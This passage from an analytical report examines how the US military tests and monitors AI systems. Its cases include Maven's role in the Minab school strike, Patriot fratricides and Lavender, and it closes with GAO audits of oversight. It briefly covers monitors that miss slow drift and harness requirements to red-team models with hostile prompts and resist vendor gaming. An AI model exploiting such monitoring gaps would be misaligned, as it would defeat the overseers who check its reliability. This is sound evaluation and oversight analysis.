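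Ukrainian drone makers are known for similarly short update cycles. Crews report directly to manufacturers when Russian jamming or camouflage changes, and the manufacturers may send out altered software within weeks or even days. Crews also have an advantage in confirming outcomes because they often watch the drone's video until just before impact. But they tend to lose the video when jamming is heaviest, so the flights they can check most easily are again the least difficult ones. A short cycle shows that a manufacturer can respond quickly, but to show that the response worked, the manufacturer would have to record hit rates by software version and type of jamming.

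US Central Command is shortening the cycle by letting operators build models themselves. The CDAO chose a system from the company Raft that operators can use to train, deploy and assess vision models without data science expertise (ExecutiveBiz's *Raft Wins CDAO OTA for AI Mission System*). This could be very useful when a new type of drone appears overnight. However, the person who trains the model would also be judging it, which an independent test dataset is meant to prevent. Testers could keep a withheld dataset on the same network and automatically test every new model on it, showing operators only the score.

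### Mystic Depot, the Pentagon's request for a test harness

Frequent retesting needs equipment that individual programmes often lack. A survey quoted in the CDAO slides found that programmes were investing in their own test resources but still wanted shared ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon also lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, particularly for open-ended or adaptive uses.

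In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to supply both for an effort called Mystic Depot. The harness would be shared software that connects to any vendor's model, runs the tests, and scores and reports the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), it must work on unclassified and classified networks, including those with no outside connection. It must also take in new models automatically, keep monitoring them, attack them with hostile prompts and simulate failing networks.

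The benchmarks are meant to break each mission into tasks that testers can score, and to set fair baselines using open models (ExecutiveGov). They must also be hard for the companies being tested to game.

The most demanding requirement is to compare people alone, AI alone and the two as a team. The unit wants to know whether teams achieve better outcomes "than either humans or AI alone", as Peck quoted the announcement. The manual on operational testing does not require this comparison, and in Vaccaro's collection of experiments the average human-AI pair did not outperform the better of the two alone. Experts are also to assess workload and usability.

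A test harness can automate only part of this. It could run a new model on 10,000 pictures overnight, but measuring the team score still requires analysts. If twenty analysts each spent two hours on every new version, each version would take 40 analyst-hours. At one new version every six days, that would be about 2,400 hours a year. The people-only score changes more slowly, so testers could reuse it. They would probably have to reserve full team trials for large updates and run only the automated tests on the rest.

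Proposals were due by 24 March. No award appears to have been publicly announced by early October 2026, so Mystic Depot is better evidence of what the Pentagon thinks it should measure than of what it can measure now.

### Evidence with an expiry date

An AI agent with a lasting memory can change without an update. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea while officers change shifts. It passes on its own inferences along with what the sensors detected, without marking which is which. After some weeks, the agent's behaviour may depend heavily on those inferences. Its version number would be the same, so a rule requiring a retest after each new release wouldn't trigger one.

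Wiping the memory would restore the agent that the testers examined, but it would also remove what the officers find useful. Richard and colleagues describe another option, a frozen copy with the original model, settings and starting memory. Testers periodically give the copy and the working agent the same sample of live inputs and compare their behaviour. If two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 5% of cases by chance, but the working agent disagrees with it on 15%, the memory probably explains the difference. The working agent's answers may be better, though, because its memory includes last week's fighting and the copy's does not. Someone must still examine the cases to find out.

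Monitors that keep updating their baseline are good at detecting sudden changes but can miss a slow decline. For example, a monitor might compare each week's accuracy with the average of the previous four weeks and raise an alarm after a fall of five points. If accuracy declines by half a point every week, the monitor will measure a fall of only 1.25 points each time and never raise the alarm, even after 20 weeks and a loss of ten points. With a fixed baseline, it would raise the alarm in the tenth week. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend pairing such monitors with a fixed reference.

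They would also have evidence expire when behaviour changes by a set amount or someone installs new software. A programme might declare its test results valid for 60 days, or until the agent and its frozen copy disagree on 15% of cases, or until another agent joins the group. These numbers would be largely guesswork at present. Richard and colleagues describe how much change should lead to retesting or withdrawal as a primary unresolved issue, and many of the methods they review are untested in military use. Even a rough expiry date is probably better than none, because it obliges someone to renew the evidence or admit it has lapsed.

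### Monitoring the operator's trust

The log of the analyst's actions can also show changes in her trust. Suppose she used to reject 12% of the classifier's labels, and now rejects 3% and spends half as long on each label. The classifier may have improved, or she may have stopped checking. The second explanation is more worrying if the software has also detected input drift. A supervisor can find out whether she is still checking by giving her some pictures with known answers.

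Researchers have tried to automate judgments of whether users trust a system too much. In *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), a chatbot estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The trust estimate depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers and partly on ratings she gives. If estimated trust exceeds estimated trustworthiness by more than a set threshold, the program classes her as over-trusting and warns her.

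The researchers ran 15 sessions with 144 recorded steps, using hiring, financial and legal tasks, and found three faults in their own design. M started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the specific task. Lower thresholds for riskier tasks did not make the system's responses reflect the risk. The program responded to over-trust with explanations, although correcting the chatbot's answer had narrowed the gap in all six cases where this was tried. Six cases from a civilian prototype are too few to recommend a remedy, but the faults are useful warnings for anyone building a military version.

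Subtracting one overall score from another also doesn't show whether the analyst can tell correct labels from wrong ones, which matters most to her. If the classifier is right 85% of the time and she accepts 85% of its labels, the gap is zero and she appears perfectly calibrated. But if she accepts correct and wrong labels equally often, the pair will score only 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% in a yes/no task, about ten points worse than the classifier alone. Ding and colleagues reached a related conclusion, that the program should compare the underlying evidence rather than two summary scores.

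M is also a difficulty in their prototype, because the evidence for it came from a human observer who annotated each step. Placing an observer beside every analyst would be expensive, and in combat the observer would often not know the right answer either. Planted errors seem a better tool for a headquarters, provided the system removes them before they can reach anyone who chooses targets.

### Do frequent updates undo the evidence?

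After an update, the test report and the analyst's sense of when to doubt the system are still based on the old version. A force that updates every week might never have a system that anyone has properly tested or knows how to use. The speed figures don't reflect this drawback.

The Pentagon recently began replacing Anthropic's language models, including those in Maven, after a dispute over restrictions on their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. These are impressions of how pleasant and fast the models are, not measurements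 of how often they are wrong. Michael's argument for using several models is reasonable, since one supplier may fall behind. But each additional model needs its own test record, and staff who switch between models have to learn the errors each one tends to make.

The usual response to a new version is regression testing, in which testers rerun the old tests to check that the new version can still do everything the old one could. For a classifier, this takes little effort and can restore much of the dataset evidence within hours. It works best if testers look beyond the overall score. Suppose version 4 labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and version 5 labels 930 correctly. Version 5 might have corrected 60 old errors and made 30 new ones. It is very probably the better model, but the new errors may be in pictures of forest, where the analyst learned long ago that she could trust the labels.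 She should see some of these errors before she starts work with version 5.

Scores on the same 1,000 pictures also become inflated as developers use them to choose between versions. Saving data, as the CDAO advises, helps with this. A programme that held back 12,000 pictures could test on 1,000 new ones each month for a year, although the last of them would show the battlefield as it was about a year earlier.

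Staged release deals with faults that the old tests cannot reveal. In the first stage, version 5 can run in the background on live pictures while analysts still see only version 4's labels. If each label is simply "launcher" or "not launcher", the two versions will disagree on 90 of 1,000 pictures like those in the example. Staff need to identify only those 90 vehicles to find out which version is better, because on the other 910 the versions are both right or both wrong. This helps because confirmed outcomes are scarce. The background run does not show how analysts will respond to the new labels, so a few of them then use version 5 before everyone else does.

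The second stage can reveal more the longer it lasts. If a force has 200 engagements a day and uses version 5 in a tenth of them, staff who confirm one outcome in 20 will get one confirmed outcome a day from the new version. They could detect a collapse to 50% accuracy in about eight days, but detecting a fall to 80% would take 69 days. If another update arrives after six days, they will have only six confirmed outcomes and will have learned very little. During a longer trial, however, the other nine-tenths of the force must keep using a version that the enemy may already have defeated. The Pentagon's rule that new models should reach users within 30 days also leaves little time for a longer trial.

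The reply therefore succeeds for small changes to a classifier, where most of the old evidence still applies and testers can measure the difference directly. Richard and colleagues mention plans that approve a limited range of changes in advance, like those American regulators accept for medical devices. A command might require only a regression test after retraining on more pictures from the same sensor, but new trials with analysts for a new sensor. Replacing one company's language model with another's is a much larger change. Testers can rerun the old tests to check whether the new model completes the same tasks, but the staff's experience of the old model's mistakes may help them little or even mislead them.

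## What combat has shown

Armed forces rarely publish the logs of systems they use in combat, so most of what outsiders know comes from accident inquiries, leaks, interviews and manufacturers. Outsiders can use these sources to learn how a failure happened, including what the software displayed, who believed it and which checks missed the mistake, but not how often such failures happen. Calculating that rate would require a count of every use, including those in which nobody noticed an error. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, and at least one of them was a school. These figures don't establish an error rate of 0.1%, because nobody has published an equally close examination of the other targets.

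### Patriot crews in 2003

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles from the ground. In 2003 its software used rules written by programmers rather than machine learning, but its crews had the same problem as the analyst with her classifier. They had very little time to decide whether to believe the label the software gave each object on the radar. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq that year. Official inquiries established most of the facts, but people still disagree about how much blame belongs to the crews, the software and the missing equipment.

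On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, because the criteria for that label were very broad. The battery received no valid electronic identification from the aircraft, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited what its crew knew about other aircraft in the area. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that they were fully trained, but mostly on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

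Eleven days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to readiness in case the missile was real, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review in 2005. It found faults in electronic identification and in how units shared information. It also criticised how crews used the Patriot system, which was largely automatic and relied on operators who had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in the war, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

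This is the base-rate problem again. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. If it mistook one in 1,000, there would be 41 false missiles, and more than four in five missile labels would be wrong. A test with many incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft could give good results and still be a poor guide to how far to trust a label in this war.

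John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying tracks. The Army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught crews about it. If he is right, giving crews the existing test results would have helped more than further testing.

Scharre contrasts Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system for ships, which also has automatic modes. An Aegis captain approves a set of rules, called doctrine, that sets which kinds of object the software may engage and how much it may do on its own. Crews adapt these rules to the mission and test them before relying on them. In his account, Patriot crews were much more likely to treat the automation as a finished product.

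The two systems did not face the same traffic or threats in 2003, so comparing them cannot show how many shootdowns the Navy's approach would have prevented. Serious mistakes have also occurred on Aegis ships. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification, and in December 2024 the Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. Both of the jet's crew members survived.

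### What officers said about Lavender

The evidence from Gaza is much more contested. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender"* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and then let units adopt Lavender's lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man.

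The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides therefore disagree about what the software did and how carefully people reviewed its output, and neither has published logs or a test report that could settle the dispute.

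If the officers' account is accurate, the army ran a meaningful test. A random sample of 300 names would estimate a precision of 90% to within about three and a half percentage points. But the same result implies about 3,700 wrong names in a list of 37,000, and the reported review could have removed few of them. Checking that the target was a man would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother.

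Even the 90% figure depends on how "militant" was defined. One of Abraham's sources said the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have marked some misidentifications as correct.

### Ukrainian drones in the last few hundred metres

Pilots steer most small Ukrainian attack drones by video from an onboard camera. Jamming or a hill often breaks the connection between pilot and drone just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the connection fails.

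In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the drones' success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each success falls from nearly seven to fewer than two. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute reported the same year that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted drones failed to reach their targets, which means 20–40% did reach them. The improvement over an average crew may therefore be smaller than Bondar's figures suggest, though a drone can reach its target without destroying it.

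Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial, and crews probably choose when to use guidance. Suppose guided drones hit 70% of exposed vehicles and 10% of camouflaged ones, while piloted drones hit 50% and 10%. If crews send four-fifths of their guided drones against exposed vehicles and four-fifths of their piloted drones against camouflaged ones, guided drones will hit 58% of their targets overall and piloted drones 18%. That 40-point gap would be twice the 20-point benefit of guidance against exposed vehicles, and guidance would provide no benefit against camouflaged ones.

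Developers' accounts suggest that camouflage limits the software. Ihor Matviyuk of the drone company Aero Center estimated that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets, and he blamed camouflage for the rest. His estimate is for finding targets, which is harder than following one that a pilot has marked. Hit rates also do not show whether the pilot marked the right thing. Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said they left the final decision to strike to a human operator.

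### Maven in the war with Iran

Iran's fixed military sites were much easier to find than a tank under netting. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had many of them on file before the war. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that such a target would normally come from a list the command has built up over decades and military lawyers review. They said the military's AI was mostly designed to help find unknown or moving targets.

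Maven's main contribution to the opening strikes may therefore have been to organise existing information. The platform combined more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Anthropic's language model Claude scanned and summarised documents. Military Times reports that Claude also ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The common statement that Maven "generated" about 1,000 targets on the first day does not show how many were new and how many were existing entries in a new order. The difference matters for testing because a recognition test checks whether software can find a site, not whether an existing entry is still correct.

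The tempo of the strikes is better documented than their accuracy. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and War on the Rocks puts the opening tempo at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Staff used Maven to prepare proposed target lists and check that targets fitted the operation's objectives, doing in minutes much of what had previously taken hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final say over what to attack and when.

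None of these figures measures how often staff chose the wrong site. A small error rate also matters more at this volume. If one strike in 1,000 was aimed at a misidentified site, 13,000 strikes would include 13 such errors. Testers would have needed nearly 3,000 trials without an error to rule out a rate that high.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while it was in session. There is no final count of the dead. Iranian state media initially reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), and later 168. Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers (WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026)).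 Bloomberg gives more than 150, at least 123 of them children.

President Trump at first blamed Iran without evidence. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. In September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the US government rejected its findings.

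The causes are less certain than who was responsible, because the Pentagon has not released its inquiry report. Most of the detail comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, and from the Los Angeles Times. In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, although the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon official said the inquiry was still going on (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

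The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. An Associated Press assessment of satellite pictures, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the building had been fenced off and converted more than a decade before the strike. Amnesty International dated the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. Officials cited by Bloomberg said that walls and separate entrances were in place by about 2017, and that pictures from 2018 showed bright paint, a football field and markings for children's activities. The school also had its own website.

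American analysts noticed some of these changes, and in 2019 one of them recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times report. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

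The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. But pictures from 2019 should have shown a wall that was there by 2017 and a football field that was there in 2018. The pictures may have been older than reported or too poor to show these details, or the officials may have seen the signs of a school without recognising them. Newer pictures would have solved the first two problems but not necessarily the third.

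The decision to open the war with an overwhelming assault then reduced the time for review, because staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. The New Indian Express reported that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all took part in reviewing the proposed target, and that confidence in the site being military stayed high throughout. Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

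American doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, that checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets, but it is still unclear whether it used target vetting.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. This would be a slightly unusual form of automation bias. In the laboratory experiments, people mostly accepted wrong answers from the software, while here staff may have treated the lack of a warning as evidence that the record was sound. But the public accounts include no logs or interviews showing that a particular reviewer skipped a check for this reason, so over-reliance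 remains the investigators' reported judgment.

### Was it a human error or an AI error?

According to Hindustan Times, Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting errors in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. The former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March mostly agreed, and blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought that the Americans had almost certainly fired at coordinates they had been given, and that AI was not the main problem.

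They are probably right about where the error began. An outdated database entry can cause a wrong strike without any AI, and no public evidence shows that a model misclassified an image of the school or decided to attack it. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

However, this does not rule out a failure of the staff and software together. The former officials explained how the wrong entry got into the database. The officials whom Bloomberg interviewed months later also explained why nobody caught it, which they said was partly because people expected the software to do so. Both accounts can be true. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was responsible for the quality of the data, but that users can come to expect AI to do things outside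 its formal role. Even if a contract settles who is liable, a tired officer may not know which checks the software performs.

For the same reason, the number of reviewers is less reassuring than it seems. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the error, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. But if they all relied on the same entry and old picture, the chance that all five would miss it might be close to 50%. This resembles the problem of several versions of a program failing on the same input.

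### What could have caught it

Any answer is an inference, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and nobody has reported running the relevant tests. A dataset test of image recognition, one of the four sources of trust, would probably have missed the problem. Maven's modest published scores were for objects such as tanks, and a better score would not have shown whether a building's entry in the target database was out of date. If testers had taken their labels from that database, they would even have marked a model wrong for correctly recognising the school.

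Data records are more promising if a programme keeps them for the files staff act on as well as for training pictures. A target file could show the date of its newest picture, when someone last checked what the site was used for, and which other databases that person searched. For Minab, these fields might have shown that the newest picture was several years old and listed no search of the system containing the 2019 note.

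A human-in-the-loop test with planted outdated records seems the most likely to have exposed the weakness. Testers could take 300 real target files and confirm the current use of each site. They would then restore the old entry in 15 files where a former base had become a school, a clinic or a warehouse. They would leave the newer evidence where staff could find it in practice, such as in commercial satellite images or an unconnected database. Two similar teams would review the files using Maven, one at a normal pace and the other at the pace of the first week of a war.

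If the first team missed five of the 15 and the second missed 12, chance would probably not explain the gap, provided the decisions were fairly independent. The commander would then know roughly how many more misses the faster pace caused. Testers could also ask staff beforehand which problems Maven would flag. If staff expected it to flag most of the stale entries and it flagged none, testers would have discovered the mistaken expectation before the war. The Pentagon's manual already requires testers to evaluate how well users predict a system's behaviour, although the manual would not cover the language model inside Maven.

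Stale target data was a familiar problem before February 2026. Some of the target data that American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and the Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in the database system in 2020. Even without hindsight, testers had good reason to plant old records in a trial. Whether they did is not public.

Continuous evaluation might also have helped, but monitoring only the model would not have, because the change was in the building. The analyst's note in 2019 did flag the problem, but it had no way of reaching anyone who could respond. Random checks of target files would reveal a widespread problem but would probably miss a rare one. If 5% of entries were wrong, checking 59 files would turn up at least one error about 95% of the time. If only one in 1,000 were wrong, the chance would be about 6%.

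A rule that covered every file would be safer. For example, a command could require a new picture and review of any site that nobody had checked for two years. If that applied to 500 of 1,000 targets and each took two hours, 25 analysts could finish in a 40-hour week. That may be impossible in the last few days before an attack, but the command could spread the work over the years it maintains the list.

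Explanations would have helped only if they led reviewers back to the evidence. A written justification that the database listed the site as a Guard facility could have accurately reported the system's reasoning and still been wrong about the site. Showing the old picture, with its date, beside a current one would have been quicker to check and would have revealed any visible change. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers who noticed something odd could ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures. A reviewer with only the old picture had little reason to ask, so an automatic comparison for every target would have been much more useful.

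Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies, but did not say how many they missed or how many of their warnings were false. Testers could measure the misses with the same 15 planted records and the false warnings with the other 285 files. They would also need to check whether reviewers become less careful when they have the tools. Suppose reviewers alone catch half of the stale records and the tools alone catch 70%. If the two work independently, together they will catch 85%. If reviewers relax and catch only a tenth of what the tools miss, the total will be 73%, only three percentage points more than the tools catch alone.

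## Audits and surveys of how testing is done

Programmes rarely publish what testing they did, so outsiders usually do not know whether a test that Manual 5000.101 prescribes took place. They do not know, for example, whether testers planted old records in a trial of Maven before the war with Iran. The best substitutes for this information are audits, which examine staffing and documents, and surveys of the people involved. Two studies that the Government Accountability Office published in 2026 are the most informative.

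### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its civilian staff and drop work that was redundant or not required by law. From January to June 2026, the GAO studied the order's effects. It compared the office's staff positions before and after the order, read documents and interviewed officials, including the action officers who assess individual weapons programmes. These methods are a good way to measure how much oversight the office can provide, but they do not measure the quality of any particular test.

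The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Twenty of the 126 were vacant, so the loss of people was smaller than the loss of posts. By January 2026 the total had recovered to 45. The GAO's breakdown shows how unevenly the cuts and the recovery fell:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
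|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The May 2025 column adds up to only 89, probably because the table leaves out two directorates that the office closed. Military Times reports that one of them handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Judging by its name, it was the part of the office most closely connected with AI.

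The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the fall of 92 overstates how many lost a check they still needed. The office decided that the rest no longer needed oversight, but it is hard to know how far the loss of staff influenced those decisions.

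Although the list was shorter, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 before the cut to 3.8 after the partial recovery. The ratio is crude because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff, but it fits the action officers' accounts. They told the GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

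The action officers had a reason to emphasise the harm from the cuts, because most of their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but they were also the people best placed to see it. One gap they identified was in electronic warfare, which is important for AI because so many drones must work under jamming. The services still run their own operational tests, but an officer who knows little about jamming is less likely to notice that a service tested its drone against an unrealistically weak jammer.

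Coverage is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway that lets programmes skip some of the usual steps to field equipment within about five years. In February 2026 the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this pathway, or about 14%. The low share is partly because the pathway is outside the office's formal mandate, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight there. Action officers feared that the services could use the pathway to avoid tests required by law. Military Times points out that this is a warning about risk, and that the GAO did not confirm any case in which the office had missed a fault in a fielded weapon.

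Hegseth defended the cuts by saying that the office had accumulated redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times reported at the time that he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. Congress told the office to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing within 60 days of a 2026 spending act becoming law. The office had not submitted that report by May, so its own assessment is not public.

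### The audit of responsible AI

The second study, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 14 October 2026. It looked at the Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme, a set of principles, tenets and tools that are supposed to make AI safe enough for troops to adopt quickly. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. According to Military Times, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

A completion rate of 55% is a poor measure of progress on testing, because it counts every effort equally. One of the first efforts the department completed was to have its components, such as the services and defence agencies, appoint people to lead on responsible AI, which is much easier than developing a reliable way to test a language model. A better measure would be how many of the efforts that produce test tools or test data are finished.

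The Responsible AI Division within the Chief Digital and AI Office is supposed to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, but only three of its ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026. The department had 378 reported uses of AI that month. Three people could write guidance for all of them but could not check in depth whether each programme followed it. The division also organises a council where components discuss shared problems, but the council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

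The GAO also surveyed ten components about one use of AI each, including target recognition and AI agents. KJZZ reports that six had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment. This may be a good sign, because it shows that they had at least looked for risks. It is more worrying that four officials said their system's requirements did not align with the responsible AI tenets, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it entered service.

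Some of the projects were at an early stage, when not knowing is more excusable. Ten cases are also too few to describe all 378. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the survey shows that the problem exists in some programmes that knew they were answering an auditor.

The department agreed to the GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. A stronger reason to doubt that it will follow through is that officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The department has also been slow to carry out an earlier recommendation to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. It partly agreed with that recommendation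 and produced a plan in August 2024, but the GAO still listed it as open in September 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that the GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on that recommendation.

### A strategy that rewards speed

These audits measured the Pentagon against plans it made before 2026, and its priorities have since changed. The AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. It also requires monthly reports on how fast the department's leading AI projects deploy their tools, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

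The Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute, meets every month to deal with possible "blockers", including testing, certification, contracting, hiring and restrictions on sharing data. Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). No list of the board's waivers appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has waived any tests.

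The strategy also changed what "responsible AI" means. The GAO reports that the term now includes using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. A programme could meet that condition by changing its contract, without finding out how often the model is wrong.

Testers can work within the 30-day rule if they have the tasks, the correct answers and the analysts ready before the model arrives. In the earlier example of 20 analysts who each spend two hours on a new version, the sessions could take place in a single day. Thirty days is far too short if testers start preparing after the release, and it is always too short to show how an analyst's trust changes over several months. The rule therefore makes permanent test equipment, such as the shared harness planned under Mystic Depot, more urgent.

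On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in defence and intelligence. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, it calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft adds that testing should be rigorous throughout a system's life.

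One clause could help testers considerably by requiring agencies to ensure that no supplier can modify a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company updated a language model without telling the government, staff might be using an untested version while the good report on file described the old one. The clause would prevent that if someone retested the model before approving the change.

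War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it, yet repeats the demand for deployment within a month. This seems a serious weakness, because the deadline is easy to check and the duty to test is vague, so a manager who is short of time will probably put the deadline first. Civil-liberties groups have a different complaint. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that the memorandum supports constitutional rights and privacy only in words.

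In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon, in a way that could radically change the American approach.

Congress has added some duties that the board cannot waive. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both the House and Senate committee versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 included teams to oversee and assess AI models. The final act, which became law in December 2025, kept such a team in section 1533. The team has until mid-2027 to produce a framework for assessing models, by which time the 30-day rule will have been in force for well over a year.

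### Does delay cost more than error?

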